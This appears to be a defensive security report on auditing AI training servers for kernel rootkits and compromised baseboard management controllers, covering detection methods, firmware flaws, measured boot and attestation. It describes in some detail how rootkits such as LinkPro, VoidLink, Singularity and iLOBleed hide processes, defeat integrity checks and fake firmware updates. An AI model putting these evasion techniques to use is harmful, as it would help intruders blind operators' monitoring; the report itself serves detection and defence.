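LinkPro hides its programs but not its maps (tables of shared data) or links (the records of where programs attach), so bpftool still lists those along with LinkPro's process number. LinkPro also writes "HIDING NEXT_ID" to the kernel's trace output each time it hides a program. A later version could easily fix both mistakes.

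Searching the disk for known rootkit files is no more dependable. An intruder can alter a file without changing what it does, so Elastic recommends looking at behaviour while the rootkit runs.

A record made when code loads is harder to falsify than a list made afterwards. Susini and Muir describe a sensor from Datadog, which sells security monitoring. It notes which kernel helper functions each new eBPF program can call, before the program runs. The sensor has rules for a few that have little use in normal monitoring:

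- `bpf_probe_write_user` changes another program's memory. VoidLink uses it to hide connections.
- `bpf_override_return` replaces the result of a kernel function. LinkPro uses it to shorten the program list.
- `bpf_send_signal` can kill a process. A rootkit in a campaign called Atomic Arch uses it to kill debuggers that try to examine it.

Susini and Muir give no false-alarm rate. They argue that load time is the last moment when the kernel's view of an eBPF program can be trusted, but this is true only if the kernel was clean when the sensor started, because a module loaded earlier could interfere with the sensor.

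Elastic recommends an audit rule that records every kernel module load. VoidLink's newest version waits three seconds after loading before it installs its hooks, so a scan run immediately after the load can finish and find nothing, but the audit rule still records the load. Singularity comes with a script that truncates logs, so the records need to go to another machine straight away.

### Comparing two views

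Cross-view comparison detects a rootkit only if the rootkit has falsified one source of information and not the other. Elastic provides a script that compares the output of `ps` with a listing of /proc, but both rely on the getdents64 system call. VoidLink hooks that call and removes the hidden process from both lists, so they would match. The script's other test, which compares `ss` with /proc/net/tcp, is better because the two get their information through different paths in the kernel. It still fails if VoidLink's module and eBPF program are hiding the same ports.

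Comparing `lsmod` with the directory /sys/module can reveal a module that has removed itself from only one of them. Many entries in /sys/module belong to code built into the kernel and never appear in `lsmod`. Only the entries for loadable modules contain a file called initstate, so the auditor should compare just those entries with `lsmod`.

Looking items up one at a time also helps. LinkPro intercepts requests for the next eBPF program but not requests for a particular one, so running `bpftool prog show id N` for every possible ID finds programs that the list omits. Singularity blocks the equivalent test for processes by intercepting the system calls that could confirm a process exists. A second thread in the program requesting a directory listing might still read the hidden entries, because Singularity edits the listing only after the kernel has written it to the program's memory.

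When LinkPro's eBPF hooks are unavailable, it falls back on a library that hides port 2233 from `netstat`. `ss -p` still lists the port but shows no process name beside it. An unexplained port with no process name is worth investigating, although some of the kernel's own services, such as NFS file sharing, look the same.

The best second view of a server comes from another computer. A port scan from outside misses BPFDoor but should find Singularity's default port, 8081, and probably LinkPro's 2233 unless a firewall blocks it. VoidLink discards its trigger pings without replying, so a network monitor could look for unanswered pings. Lost packets and firewalls also leave pings unanswered, so this is a weak signal unless the same server answers other pings.

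### Checking the kernel's code and timing

An integrity check looks for changes to the kernel itself. One thing it can check is the system call table, which holds the address of the function that handles each call. On a clean machine, the addresses point into the kernel's own code. VoidLink's oldest version changes this table, so the check would catch it. The later versions and Singularity use ftrace, and LinkPro uses eBPF, neither of which changes the table.

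An auditor could compare all of the kernel's code with the approved file, but the check has to allow for the changes that even healthy kernels make to their own code, including when someone uses ftrace legitimately.

Linux Kernel Runtime Guard (LKRG) is a module that checks the kernel's integrity while the machine runs. Singularity originally stopped other modules from loading, and Alves says in the comments under Alden's article that this was meant to block LKRG. An LKRG maintainer replied that the project's development version had already defeated Singularity's bypass. Alden suggested a simpler test, switching ftrace off and checking whether its status file still reads 1, but Alves says Singularity falsifies the file and then returns only headers from the trace output. Another commenter, who worked on ftrace, noted that other kernel events should still appear in that output. If an auditor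 switches event tracing on and no events appear, that is suspicious.

A rootkit's extra code also takes time to run. *Trace of the Times* (Landauer, Alton and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF probes to record when kernel functions started and finished, then looked for delays compared with a normal baseline. The method had an F1 score of 98.7% across five scenarios with different system conditions. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of rootkit activity detected. This is a good result for rootkits that hide files, but the method needs a baseline from a clean machine, and its probes depend on the suspect kernel.

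Landauer and colleagues also cite a 2024 evaluation in which no single tool reliably detected different types of rootkit. *SeqShield* (Ghodeshwar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which counting processor events detected rootkits that hooked kernel functions but missed ones that edited kernel data directly. It also cites a study that found a high false-positive rate with this method. The paper's examples concern Windows, but Linux rootkits can edit kernel data too.

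### Copying memory and examining it elsewhere

Memory forensics means saving a copy of a machine's memory and analysing it on a clean computer. The analyst can rebuild the process list, search for modules missing from the official list, and examine ftrace hooks and any eBPF programs. Memory forensics is particularly useful against the Singularity rootkit, whose documentation recommends keeping hidden files on temporary filesystems in memory. A copy taken before a reboot can contain those files.

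The capture is the weak point because, if a program on the machine makes the copy, the suspect kernel supplies the data and can change it. *Applying Memory Forensics to Rootkit Detection* (2015) cites a conference talk titled "One-Byte Modification for Breaking Memory Forensic Analysis", so the concern is not new. The kernel also keeps changing its records while the tool copies a running machine's memory, so a link in one part of the image may point to a record that was gone before the tool reached it.

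Ghodeshwar and colleagues rate memory forensics among the most effective detection methods but say it is hard to do efficiently on a live system. They cite work that avoided this problem by copying virtual machines' memory from the cloud's controller rather than from inside the machines.

### Reading memory from outside

A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can normally read a virtual machine's memory without involving that machine's kernel. In confidential virtual machines, the hardware blocks this access to protect customers from the cloud company, so the hypervisor also can't search their memory for a rootkit.

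*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for Arm's version of confidential computing. It puts the inspection code in the small, trusted manager that the hardware already allows to read the virtual machine's memory. The code finds the kernel from a processor register that holds the address of the kernel's exception handlers, then goes through the process records and checks the system call table.

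In a test on Diamorphine, an open-source rootkit, RealmEye listed the process that `ps` had omitted and identified both altered entries in the system call table. It gave no false alarms on a clean kernel. The process check should also work on LinkPro, VoidLink and Singularity, since they hide processes by filtering system calls rather than by removing the kernel's records. The table check would miss all three, except for VoidLink's oldest version.

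Listing 50 processes took 1,161,396 processor cycles, which would be about 0.4 milliseconds at 3 GHz. Finding and checking the table took 192,246,222 cycles, or about 64 milliseconds at the same speed. Times on real hardware could differ considerably, because the tests ran on a simulator that does not model processor caches and no commercial hardware was available. Each command also had a fixed overhead of about 502 microseconds.

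A malicious hypervisor could also undermine the inspection by alerting the rootkit before a scan, giving it time to restore a clean state, so RealmEye can set its own scan times. Qu and colleagues say that software inside the virtual machine cannot forge the register where the scan starts. However, Linux sets that register itself on Arm, so a rootkit with full control of the kernel may be able to change it.

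On servers without a hypervisor, auditors need another way to inspect memory, such as a DPU that reads host memory directly. Reading the disk from another computer is simpler, and a rootkit cannot hide its files from that computer unless its code is running there.

### Prevention that leaves evidence

Linux can refuse to load any module that isn't signed with an approved key. If the administrator does not require signatures, the kernel usually loads unsigned modules anyway, but logs a warning and sets a flag called a taint. Kernel lockdown, available since Linux 5.4, restricts unsigned modules and direct access to kernel memory, even for root. It can also block memory-capture tools that need the same access, so the auditor should prepare a signed tool in advance.

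Module signing does not cover eBPF programs, but recent kernels in lockdown refuse those that use `bpf_probe_write_user`, which would stop VoidLink from hiding connections from `ss`. Setting `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled=1` would not stop an intruder from installing an eBPF rootkit, because it restricts only users without the necessary privileges and the intruder already has root. Elastic recommends this setting but incorrectly says that it disables eBPF entirely.

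The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) keeps a log of file hashes. Depending on its policy, the kernel hashes each program or module before using it, adds the hash to the log and updates a value in the TPM:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the new entry)

The auditor can recalculate the TPM's value from the start of the log and compare the result with the value the TPM holds. If a rootkit deletes its own entry, the two no longer match. Even with control of the kernel, the rootkit cannot set the TPM back to an earlier value without a reboot, so the record of its loading should survive. Once loaded, though, it may be able to stop IMA from recording anything new.

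IMA measures files, so it can record the LinkPro executable but not the eBPF programs that LinkPro loads from its own memory. IMA may also miss malware that never exists as an ordinary file.

### Applying the methods to GPU nodes

Few of the difficulties on GPU nodes have direct documentation. Most are inferences from how the methods and the hardware work:

| Difficulty | Affects | Basis |
|---|---|---|
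| GPU and network drivers come from outside the main kernel | Module lists, signing | Inferred |
| Legitimate networking software uses eBPF | eBPF lists | Inferred |
| A server may have terabytes of memory | Memory forensics | Inferred |
| Training jobs are expensive to pause | Memory forensics, external reads | Documented as a general problem with live systems; the cost on GPU nodes is inferred |
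| Qu and colleagues know of no public inspection system for Intel's confidential virtual machines | External reads | Documented |

Outside drivers make the taint flag less useful, since the NVIDIA driver normally sets it on a healthy node. A GPU node with no taint may be suspicious, because Singularity clears the flag. A reader of Alden's article also noted that Singularity's ban on new modules would stop the NVIDIA driver from loading. Administrators would notice the missing GPUs, though they might blame the driver. Alves planned to remove the ban.

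Some operators build these drivers on the node. If they keep the signing key there too, an intruder with root can sign a rootkit with it. Signing drivers on a separate machine is safer. VoidLink's disguise as AMD memory encryption support would work poorly on a DGX B300, which has Intel processors.

Kubernetes networking systems such as Cilium load many eBPF programs, including ones attached to network interfaces. The auditor needs a list of approved programs and can compare nodes using each program's tag, a short hash of its instructions. LinkPro removes existing filters from the network interface it uses before adding its own, so a missing Cilium program could be as strong a sign of a rootkit as an unapproved program.

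The main difficulty in capturing memory is scale. Copying 2 TB of memory from one server takes at least 160 seconds over a 100 Gb/s link, or 4.4 hours at 1 Gb/s. In synchronous training, pausing one server stalls all the others. For a job on 6,144 GPUs, the size of Beam's pretraining run, a 160-second pause wastes about 273 GPU-hours. If each server held eight GPUs, memory images of all 768 servers would take up about 1.5 PB.

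An auditor can avoid most of this disruption by capturing memory from a sample of nodes between jobs, before anyone reboots them. A rootkit in the host kernel normally stays there when a job ends. Reading only the relevant kernel records from outside, as RealmEye does, would be much faster, but Qu and colleagues did not test it on a GPU server. Many GPU servers also run Linux directly on the hardware, so there is no hypervisor or similar software beneath it to read the records.

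## The management controller on every server

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, flash chip and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. HPE's version is iLO and Dell's is iDRAC. An auditor who has removed a rootkit from a server's kernel still needs to examine the BMC, because an intruder who controls it can put the rootkit back.

### What a BMC can reach

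HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, has studied BMCs since 2013. Moore, in *Lights Out*, the slides for a 2026 talk, lists what they can do:

| A BMC can | An intruder could use this to |
|---|---|
| Switch the server on or off, or reset it | Stop a training job or force a restart |
| Show the server's screen and type on its keyboard | Act as an administrator at the console |
| Present a virtual USB disk | Start the server from a different operating system |
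| Update the BIOS and other firmware | Place a second implant below Linux |
| Read and write the host's memory, on some boards | Copy secrets or change the running kernel |

In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers describe using the BMC's remote keyboard and screen on a real server to change the boot settings and get a command shell on the host without a host password. Secure Boot, which makes a server refuse unsigned boot code, was off on that machine, but the researchers found they could also disable it from the BMC by writing to the flash chip that stores the host's boot settings.

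How much host memory the BMC can access depends on the board. On HPE's iLO 4, the BMC can read and write a 16 MB window of host memory. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018, *Subverting your server through its BMC*) used direct memory access from an iLO 4 to take over the host's operating system. Moore found this harder on boards with BMC chips from ASPEED, which many server makers use. On some of those boards the IOMMU can block the access, although an intruder who can change the BIOS settings may be able to turn the IOMMU off.

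The host can also control the BMC. Many servers have an internal link called KCS, through which Linux can send commands to the BMC. On BMCs that run OpenBMC, a widely used open-source system, any program with root privileges on the host can use this link, without a BMC password, to add a BMC account or change an account's password. An intruder can therefore move from the host to the BMC without sending anything over the management network.

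### Why a reinstalled server can still hold an implant

A BMC runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the host processors have run any code. It keeps running after the host shuts down and stops only when the mains power is cut. Security software on the host can't monitor it because the BMC is a separate computer.

Reinstalling Linux or replacing the host's disk doesn't remove an implant from the baseboard management controller (BMC), which keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on its own flash chip. A firmware update does write to that chip, but on many servers the BMC's existing firmware installs the update and reports whether it worked, so an implant in that firmware can skip the update and report success.

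### iLOBleed

An implant called iLOBleed did this. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published an analysis of it in December 2021 after investigating several break-ins since 2020. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* describes it as the first known rootkit in an HPE iLO controller and says Amnpardaz had seen it only in Iran. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

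The implant was disguised as one of the iLO firmware's own modules. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the attackers used it to erase servers' disks, then set it to erase them again at intervals. An administrator who reinstalled the operating system would lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought this was a mistake, because destroying data gave people a reason to investigate an implant that could have stayed hidden for years.

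When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and simulated its progress, then displayed the new version number in the web interface and elsewhere. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that the attackers overlooked HPE's redesign of the login page between versions, so an infected server reported version 2.55 while still showing the page from version 2.30. The attackers could have fixed this by copying the new page, so auditors can't count on finding the same clue in a later implant.

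How the attackers first got in is unknown. They may have exploited old flaws in iLO over the network or reached it from a host they already controlled. HPE told a customer that the attack used CVE-2017-12542, a flaw it had patched in 2017, and that iLO 5 was not affected. The customer posted HPE's reply in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's forum.

A later poster in the thread, who said he worked for Amnpardaz, warned that installing the patch was not enough. He said an implant already on the server would fake the patch too, and an intruder could install older firmware on a clean server, infect it and then appear to upgrade it again. He said iLO 5 could block downgrades, but HPE left this setting off by default. He also said his company had seen attacks on fully patched servers, including iLO 5 servers, although it had found the persistent implant only in iLO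 4. The poster is anonymous, but Eclypsium also warns that iLO 5 servers are at risk if they accept older firmware.

A version number that a BMC reports about itself is therefore not evidence of what it is running.

Amnpardaz later released a free scanner for iLO. Padvish's *What is iLO?* explains that the scanner copies the firmware and compares it with a list of known good versions. This check is much better than reading the version number. But a copy made by software may still pass through the suspect controller, so a more sophisticated implant could supply a clean copy in place of the real firmware.

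### Three sets of failed checks

The firmware company AMI supplies its MegaRAC BMC software to many server makers. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025). The listing shows that somebody used the flaw in a real attack, but not that they left an implant behind.

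The 2024 flaw lets an intruder get past the login by forging one HTTP header, part of the information sent with a web request. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* explains how an earlier MegaRAC flaw, from 2023, worked. Some BMCs accepted requests without a password if they came from the server's internal link to the host. The software used the headers to decide where a request had come from, but the sender writes the headers, so an outsider could pass as the host. The 2024 flaw appears to be the same kind of failure.

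NVIDIA's study also looked at AMI firmware. The researchers had no source code, so they worked backwards from a firmware image. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. Moore dates the talk in which they presented the work to 2023. These are some of the failures:

- The BMC encrypted its passwords but stored the keys beside them.
- The time it took to reject a user name revealed how many of the first letters were right.
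- The login code copied text into a fixed space without checking its length, which let the researchers run their own code before logging in.
- The firmware lacked standard protections that make such errors harder to exploit, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

NVIDIA names its DGX H100 among the systems that depend on BMCs. It published warnings to its customers about the flaws while AMI prepared fixes. The study shows what an intruder could have done but reports no attacks.

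Binarly described a flaw in the check that should stop Supermicro boards from accepting forged firmware updates. The BMC calculates a hash of the signed parts of a new image and compares it with a value signed by Supermicro. A table lists the parts to include and their locations. On the affected boards, that table is part of the uploaded image, so anyone who changes the image can change the table too. The check then confirms that the original signed data is somewhere in the image, but not that the BMC will run it.

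NVIDIA's researchers first found this flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The fix limited what the table could list but did not ensure that the BMC used the right table. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly bypassed the fix, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-7937. Binarly also found a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in other Supermicro boards. An intruder needs administrator access to the BMC to exploit either flaw, but can then turn temporary access into a permanent implant.

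Binarly tested the second flaw on the X13SEM-F, a board Supermicro sells with a hardware root of trust. The altered firmware still ran because the root of trust checked only the bootloader, the first program to start, and Binarly had changed the kernel, which loads after it. The board also accepted a downgrade from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

An auditor who repeats Supermicro's signature check on a copy of the chip's contents could therefore pass an altered image. The auditor needs to compare the contents at every address with the original, including space that should be empty, because an intruder may have moved the signed data there.

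### How many BMCs are open to attack

Moore's 2026 study measured how many management devices an intruder could take over without a password. His team built a list of 170,869 internet addresses, mostly from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. A scanner tried 63 ports at each address and used 148 rules to identify what replied. Of the public hosts, 126,151 answered. The team ran the same checks on 130,448 devices inside company networks. Network World reported that this sample came from runZero's customers.

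The researchers also unpacked firmware from 40 vendors and searched it for flaws, relying heavily on language models. They confirmed 123 findings, 9 of them critical and 14 high-severity. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of these, but can exploit four sequences of flaws, in three vendors' software, without one.

| Exploitable without credentials | Public internet | Company networks |
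|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Using flaws known before the study | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Including the new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The two rows describe the same devices, and the flaws existed before Moore reported them, so the increase does not mean that the devices became less secure during the study. For these rows, his slides use a public total slightly smaller than the 126,151 hosts that answered.

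The public figures also include 27,796 decoys, which researchers and security companies set up to attract attackers. The scanner identified them and ran no further checks on them, but Moore left them in the total. Without them, the public share would be about 29%, close to the figure for company networks. The company sample contained no decoys, but it wasn't random, and the slides don't show how many of its devices were in AI clusters.

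All these figures come from the slide deck subtitled "BMCs are still broken, and we have the receipts". Press reports often give increases from 12% to about 30% inside companies and from 8% to 21% on the internet. Those match Moore's other deck, which also counts default and weak passwords.

Many BMCs use an older management protocol called IPMI, which exposes information about their passwords. During an IPMI login, the BMC sends a code calculated from the account's password before the caller has proved their identity. The caller can then test password guesses against the code on another computer, so the BMC records no failed logins. A software patch can't remove this weakness, because the IPMI standard requires the BMC to send the code.

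Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports a separate 2026 measurement by the security company Lava, which found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 (67%) sent such a code. Lava judged that about a third of the codes would reveal the password, because those passwords were either in a public word list or in a predictable factory format.

Factory passwords can be weak even when each server has a different one. Supermicro's are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion (26¹⁰) combinations. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. If the letters are random, each extra letter makes the search 26 times longer, so 14 letters would take the same GPUs about 52 years.

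Lava also tested two neighbouring servers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and allows security testing. Both were current Supermicro models with BMCs that anyone on the internet could reach. The provider had left the factory passwords in place, and Lava recovered both. The researchers did not log in, as BTW Media points out, and the provider closed the exposure after they reported it. Two servers at one company are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

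### Auditing the BMC

An audit should begin while the server is running, because cutting the power clears the BMC's RAM, along with any implant that exists only there. The auditor can check the network, the accounts and the links to the host first, then switch the server off and copy the flash chip's contents.

**Network exposure.** The auditor scans each BMC from several places, such as the internet, an office network, a compute node and the management network itself. Moore's open-source scanner, OOBscan, has 116 checks, none classed as destructive, and a limit of four minutes per target. The scan should cover both IPMI and Redfish, a newer management interface that uses web requests. Moore's internet scan found Redfish on 84,765 hosts and IPMI on 40,634. A scan from outside can find an open service or a known flaw, but it can't rule out an implant. The auditor should also check whether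 the BMC shares a network port with the host, which can create a hidden path into the management network.

**Accounts and settings** need a separate check because they differ between servers, so comparing the firmware with the vendor's copy won't show whether they are correct. The auditor should account for every user, login key, certificate and outside login service. Changing the passwords may not be enough. Moore found a Huawei BMC whose default key for SNMP, a monitoring protocol, gave full administrator access and still worked after a password reset.

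An implant can also be hidden in a BMC's settings. Moore describes a BMC that could restore its configuration from an unsigned backup file. The BMC calculated a checksum for the file but ignored the result. An altered backup could add a program that ran with full privileges whenever the BMC started. This left the signed firmware unchanged, and a factory reset did not remove the program. Moore's team confirmed this on about four generations of hardware.

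An implant can omit an account from the list that the BMC displays. The auditor can save that list and compare it with the accounts in the flash copy. If an account appears only in the copy, that is strong evidence that it was hidden.

**Links between host and BMC.** The auditor checks whether Linux can send commands over KCS and whether it has loaded the KCS drivers. Some ASPEED chips also have hardware links that let the host read and write the BMC's memory and flash directly. The BMC's firmware can switch these links off, but Moore found that vendors kept shipping affected chips for years after researchers disclosed the problem in 2019. If the links are open, an intruder on the host could use them to install an implant. An auditor could also use them to copy the flash chip's contents without opening the server, but would have to trust the host.

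If the host and BMC can change each other, the operator needs to isolate or clean them together, because an implant left in one can reinfect the other.

An external read is the best way to see what the BMC's flash chip contains. A technician unplugs the server, opens it and connects a device called a programmer to the chip. The BMC is off, so its firmware can't change the result. Binarly used a programmer to install its own firmware on a Supermicro board, and the same kind of tool can copy the chip's contents. On some boards, the technician may have to desolder the chip first. Other boards have a second chip with a backup image, which the auditor should copy too.

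Reading the chip takes less time than opening the server, finding the chip and putting everything back. In the Supermicro image that Binarly analysed, the last region starts almost 47 MiB into the chip, so the chip probably holds 64 MiB, or about 537 million bits. A chip programmer that reads 10 million bits per second would need 54 seconds.

The copy will also contain passwords. IPMI requires the BMC to store them in recoverable form, and on Supermicro boards the key that encrypts them is the same in every firmware image. The auditor should encrypt the copies, and the operator should change the passwords afterwards.

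The auditor needs to compare the copy with an image of the same version, obtained directly from the vendor. The Supermicro image has nine regions. Five are signed, including the bootloader, kernel and main file system, and should match the vendor's exactly. The other four are unsigned, and at least some hold settings. The auditor has to read these regions because the bootloader's settings can change what the BMC runs.

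Auditors cannot always unpack the vendor's image. Moore obtained a complete file system from 168 of 282 firmware versions. HPE's iLO firmware is one large program with no file system. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021) reports that HPE began encrypting its iLO 5 updates with version 2, which prevents a simple comparison. For some older Huawei BMCs, the decryption key never leaves a chip on the board.

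In these cases the auditor can ask the vendor for hashes or compare the chips from several servers of the same model. The comparison won't reveal an implant that someone installed on all of them, for example at the factory.

Nearly all of the costs below are estimates, because the published studies contain few figures for audits:

| Check | Server power | Cost per server | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
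| Network exposure | On | Up to 4 minutes per BMC address, with almost no labour | OOBscan's limit |
| Accounts and settings | On | A few minutes with a script | Estimate |
| Links between host and BMC | On | About a minute | Estimate |
| Copying one flash chip | Unplugged | 30 to 60 minutes of labour and downtime | Estimate |
| Comparing the copy | Either | A few minutes, after perhaps several days preparing the first server of a model | Estimate |

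For 576 servers, scanning one BMC address per server would take at most 38 hours, or much less if the auditor scans many at once. Copying the contents of one chip from each server would take 288 to 576 hours of labour. If a BMC can provide signed measurements from a separate security chip, the auditor may need to open only a sample of the servers.

### What changes on AI servers

Each of the four controllers in a DGX B300 can have its own firmware, accounts and flash chip, so checking only the main BMC is not enough. If each chip took 30 minutes to copy, one server would take two hours of labour. Some of the smaller boards may also be harder to reach.

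The controllers may also share code. Network World lists Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField cards, and Intel and Google among the users of OpenBMC. Moore found a login flaw in OpenBMC itself. In some circumstances, the software used a default key from its own code instead of the account's password. Products built on the same code can inherit the flaw, so an intruder may be able to use one method on several controllers in a server. An auditor who compares output from two controllers should check whether they run the same software, because if they do, the output may not be independent.

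GPU servers also have more components that communicate with the BMC. The BMC regularly requests information from network cards, power supplies and the GPU board over an internal management bus. Moore found that devices on this bus don't have to prove their identity, and that some BMCs don't safely check the length of their replies. A GPU or network card with altered firmware might therefore be able to attack the BMC. Moore does not report anyone doing this, but the possibility is a reason to check those devices before declaring the BMC clean.

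In a rented cluster, one management network often connects servers used by different customers. Eclypsium warns that a customer with full control of a host could move to its BMC, then across the management network to the BMCs of other customers' servers. Data centres tend to buy many identical servers, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in the rest. Moore recommends a separate virtual network for each BMC where possible. He also reports that companies renting out whole servers disable KCS to keep customers from accessing the BMC.

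Some GPU providers manage the controllers themselves. Lambda runs the BMC and the BlueField card on the servers it rents out, and restricts what the customer's operating system can do to the card. NVIDIA's NCX Infra Controller, software for managing shared AI clusters, treats each rented machine as untrustworthy and monitors it only from outside the host. This protects the monitoring from a kernel rootkit, but not from an implant in the BMC. Providers also need to check the BMC when they clean a server between customers.

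A customer with root access to a rented GPU server can examine Linux thoroughly, but usually can't log in to the baseboard management controller (BMC) or open the case. To check the BMC, the customer needs the provider's cooperation or signed evidence that doesn't depend on the BMC's own reports.

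## Checking firmware by measurement and attestation

An auditor can use attestation to check firmware without opening the server or relying on what the BMC or Linux reports about itself. The device sends signed hashes of its firmware, called measurements, to a verifier, which compares them with approved values. This works only if trustworthy code took the measurements and only the device has the signing key.

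### How a TPM records a boot

In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before handing over control, and sends the hash to the server's TPM. The TPM has 24 registers for these hashes. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, firmware uses registers 0 to 7 and the operating system uses 8 to 15. Those registers start at zero when the server starts, and software can only extend them, by the same rule that Linux uses for its IMA log of file hashes:

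new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end. SHA-256 values are too long for a readable example, so this one uses a toy hash that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The example also puts all three stages in one register.

| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with altered bootloader | Register |
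|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| BIOS | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 275 | 159 | 903 | 787 |
| Kernel | 638 | 751 | 638 | 147 |

Only the bootloader changed, but the register ends at 147 instead of 751. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (mjg59, 2023) explains that the final value depends on every measurement and their order, but doesn't reveal what the measurements were. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log that lists the measurements in order.

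The auditor checks this log the same way as an IMA log. The entries 412, 903 and 638 give 147, which matches the value the TPM signed, so the log is accurate. The auditor then compares the log with the approved list and finds that the bootloader's entry differs. If the intruder changes 903 to 275 in the log, the calculation gives 751, which doesn't match the signed value.

The altered bootloader can't remove its own measurement, because the BIOS sent it before the bootloader ran. With the toy hash, the bootloader could still produce the expected value of 751 by sending 242 in place of the kernel's measurement, since 7 × 787 + 242 = 5751, which ends in 751. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

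The BIOS is the weak point in this example because it measured itself. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source firmware, treats the platform firmware as the root of trust for measurement. If an intruder can rewrite that firmware, the altered version can send 412, the measurement of the original. The code that takes the first measurement therefore needs to be somewhere an intruder can't write, such as read-only memory in the processor or a separate security chip. The auditor should find out where each server model stores this code. If it is in ordinary flash, a clean TPM report is weak evidence about the BIOS, and only an external read will show whether the BIOS has been altered.

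Linux can continue recording measurements after the firmware finishes. Four components of systemd send measurements to the TPM and keep a shared log, and IMA keeps another, so the auditor may have three logs to collect, including the firmware's. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* warns that some firmware doesn't log every event in the standard. It also says that a change in register 1 usually comes from a new boot order, often because someone plugged in a bootable drive. A saved log from a known good boot makes such changes much easier to explain.

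### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot blocks any program that no approved key has signed, while measured boot lets programs run and records what ran. Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, but attestation needs a private key inside the chip. Anyone who obtains that private key can forge attestation reports.

BlackLotus is a bootkit, an implant that starts before the operating system. Its developer sold it for $5,000 from at least October 2022. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) describes it as the first publicly known bootkit to bypass secure boot on a fully updated Windows 11 machine.

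BlackLotus does this with genuine Microsoft files. It installs old boot programs with a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. Microsoft had not yet added these old programs to the revocation list, so computers still accepted their signatures. BlackLotus uses the flaw to add the attacker's key to a list of approved keys. A Microsoft-signed loader then starts the bootkit at every boot, and the bootkit passes secure boot's checks.

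The TPM still records the change, and BlackLotus's developer evidently knew this, because the installer suspends BitLocker, Windows's disk encryption. BitLocker can use the TPM's measurements to detect altered boot files, and would otherwise have shown the victim a recovery screen at the next start.

Microsoft compared an infected machine's boot logs and found two new entries, grubx64.efi and winload.efi. It labels both as BlackLotus components, but ESET's analysis shows that winload.efi is the victim's own Windows boot manager, which the installer had renamed. An auditor who looked up the hashes would therefore find one unknown program and one legitimate program under the wrong name.

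BlackLotus attacks Windows, so it would not run on a typical GPU node. But the list of extra keys it abuses is also common on Linux, where administrators use it to approve drivers they have built themselves. A node that builds its own NVIDIA driver may have a legitimate extra key, so the auditor should be able to name the owner of each key on the list.

Secure boot can't detect an implant in the BIOS itself, because it normally relies on the BIOS to check the programs it loads. ESET found the first such implant used in a real attack, LoJax, in 2018. Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot address this by having the processor check the BIOS, but the server maker has to turn them on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that most motherboard makers leave AMD's version unconfigured. Measured boot can also record a changed BIOS if the code that measures it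 is intact.

### How a device answers a challenge

A TPM covers the host's boot. Network cards, GPUs and BMCs need their own attestation, and many use a standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The device sends a certificate for its public key. The matching private key is unique to the device and should never leave it. The vendor signs the certificate before shipping.
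2. The verifier checks that the certificate leads back to the vendor, then sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
3. The device signs its measurements together with the nonce.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier applies its policy, for example by keeping the server out of the job queue if a measurement is wrong.

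The nonce stops an implant from resending a good report saved before the infection. A BMC that passes messages between the verifier and a network card can still block the exchange, but it can't produce the card's signature over the nonce.

Reference values normally come from the vendor. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network devices such as the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8 and supplies the values in CoRIM, a standard file format. The auditor still has to choose which firmware releases to accept.

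The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that publishes the TPM standard, warns that a verifier does not improve security if it only logs results where nobody checks them. The verifier should also run outside the servers it evaluates, or an intruder may be able to change its decision.

The whole exchange depends on the device's root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open design for this component, in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware. Chip makers build Caliptra into their own processors, GPUs or network chips, where it measures the first firmware to run, protects the device's secret and signs reports. It derives keys from the secret and the firmware's hash, so altered firmware gets different keys from the original.

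Anyone can read Caliptra's design and code, which is rarely possible with a vendor's own root of trust. But a flaw in Caliptra could affect chips from several companies. A company that supports the project may still sell chips without Caliptra, so the auditor needs the vendor to confirm whether each part in an installed server contains it.

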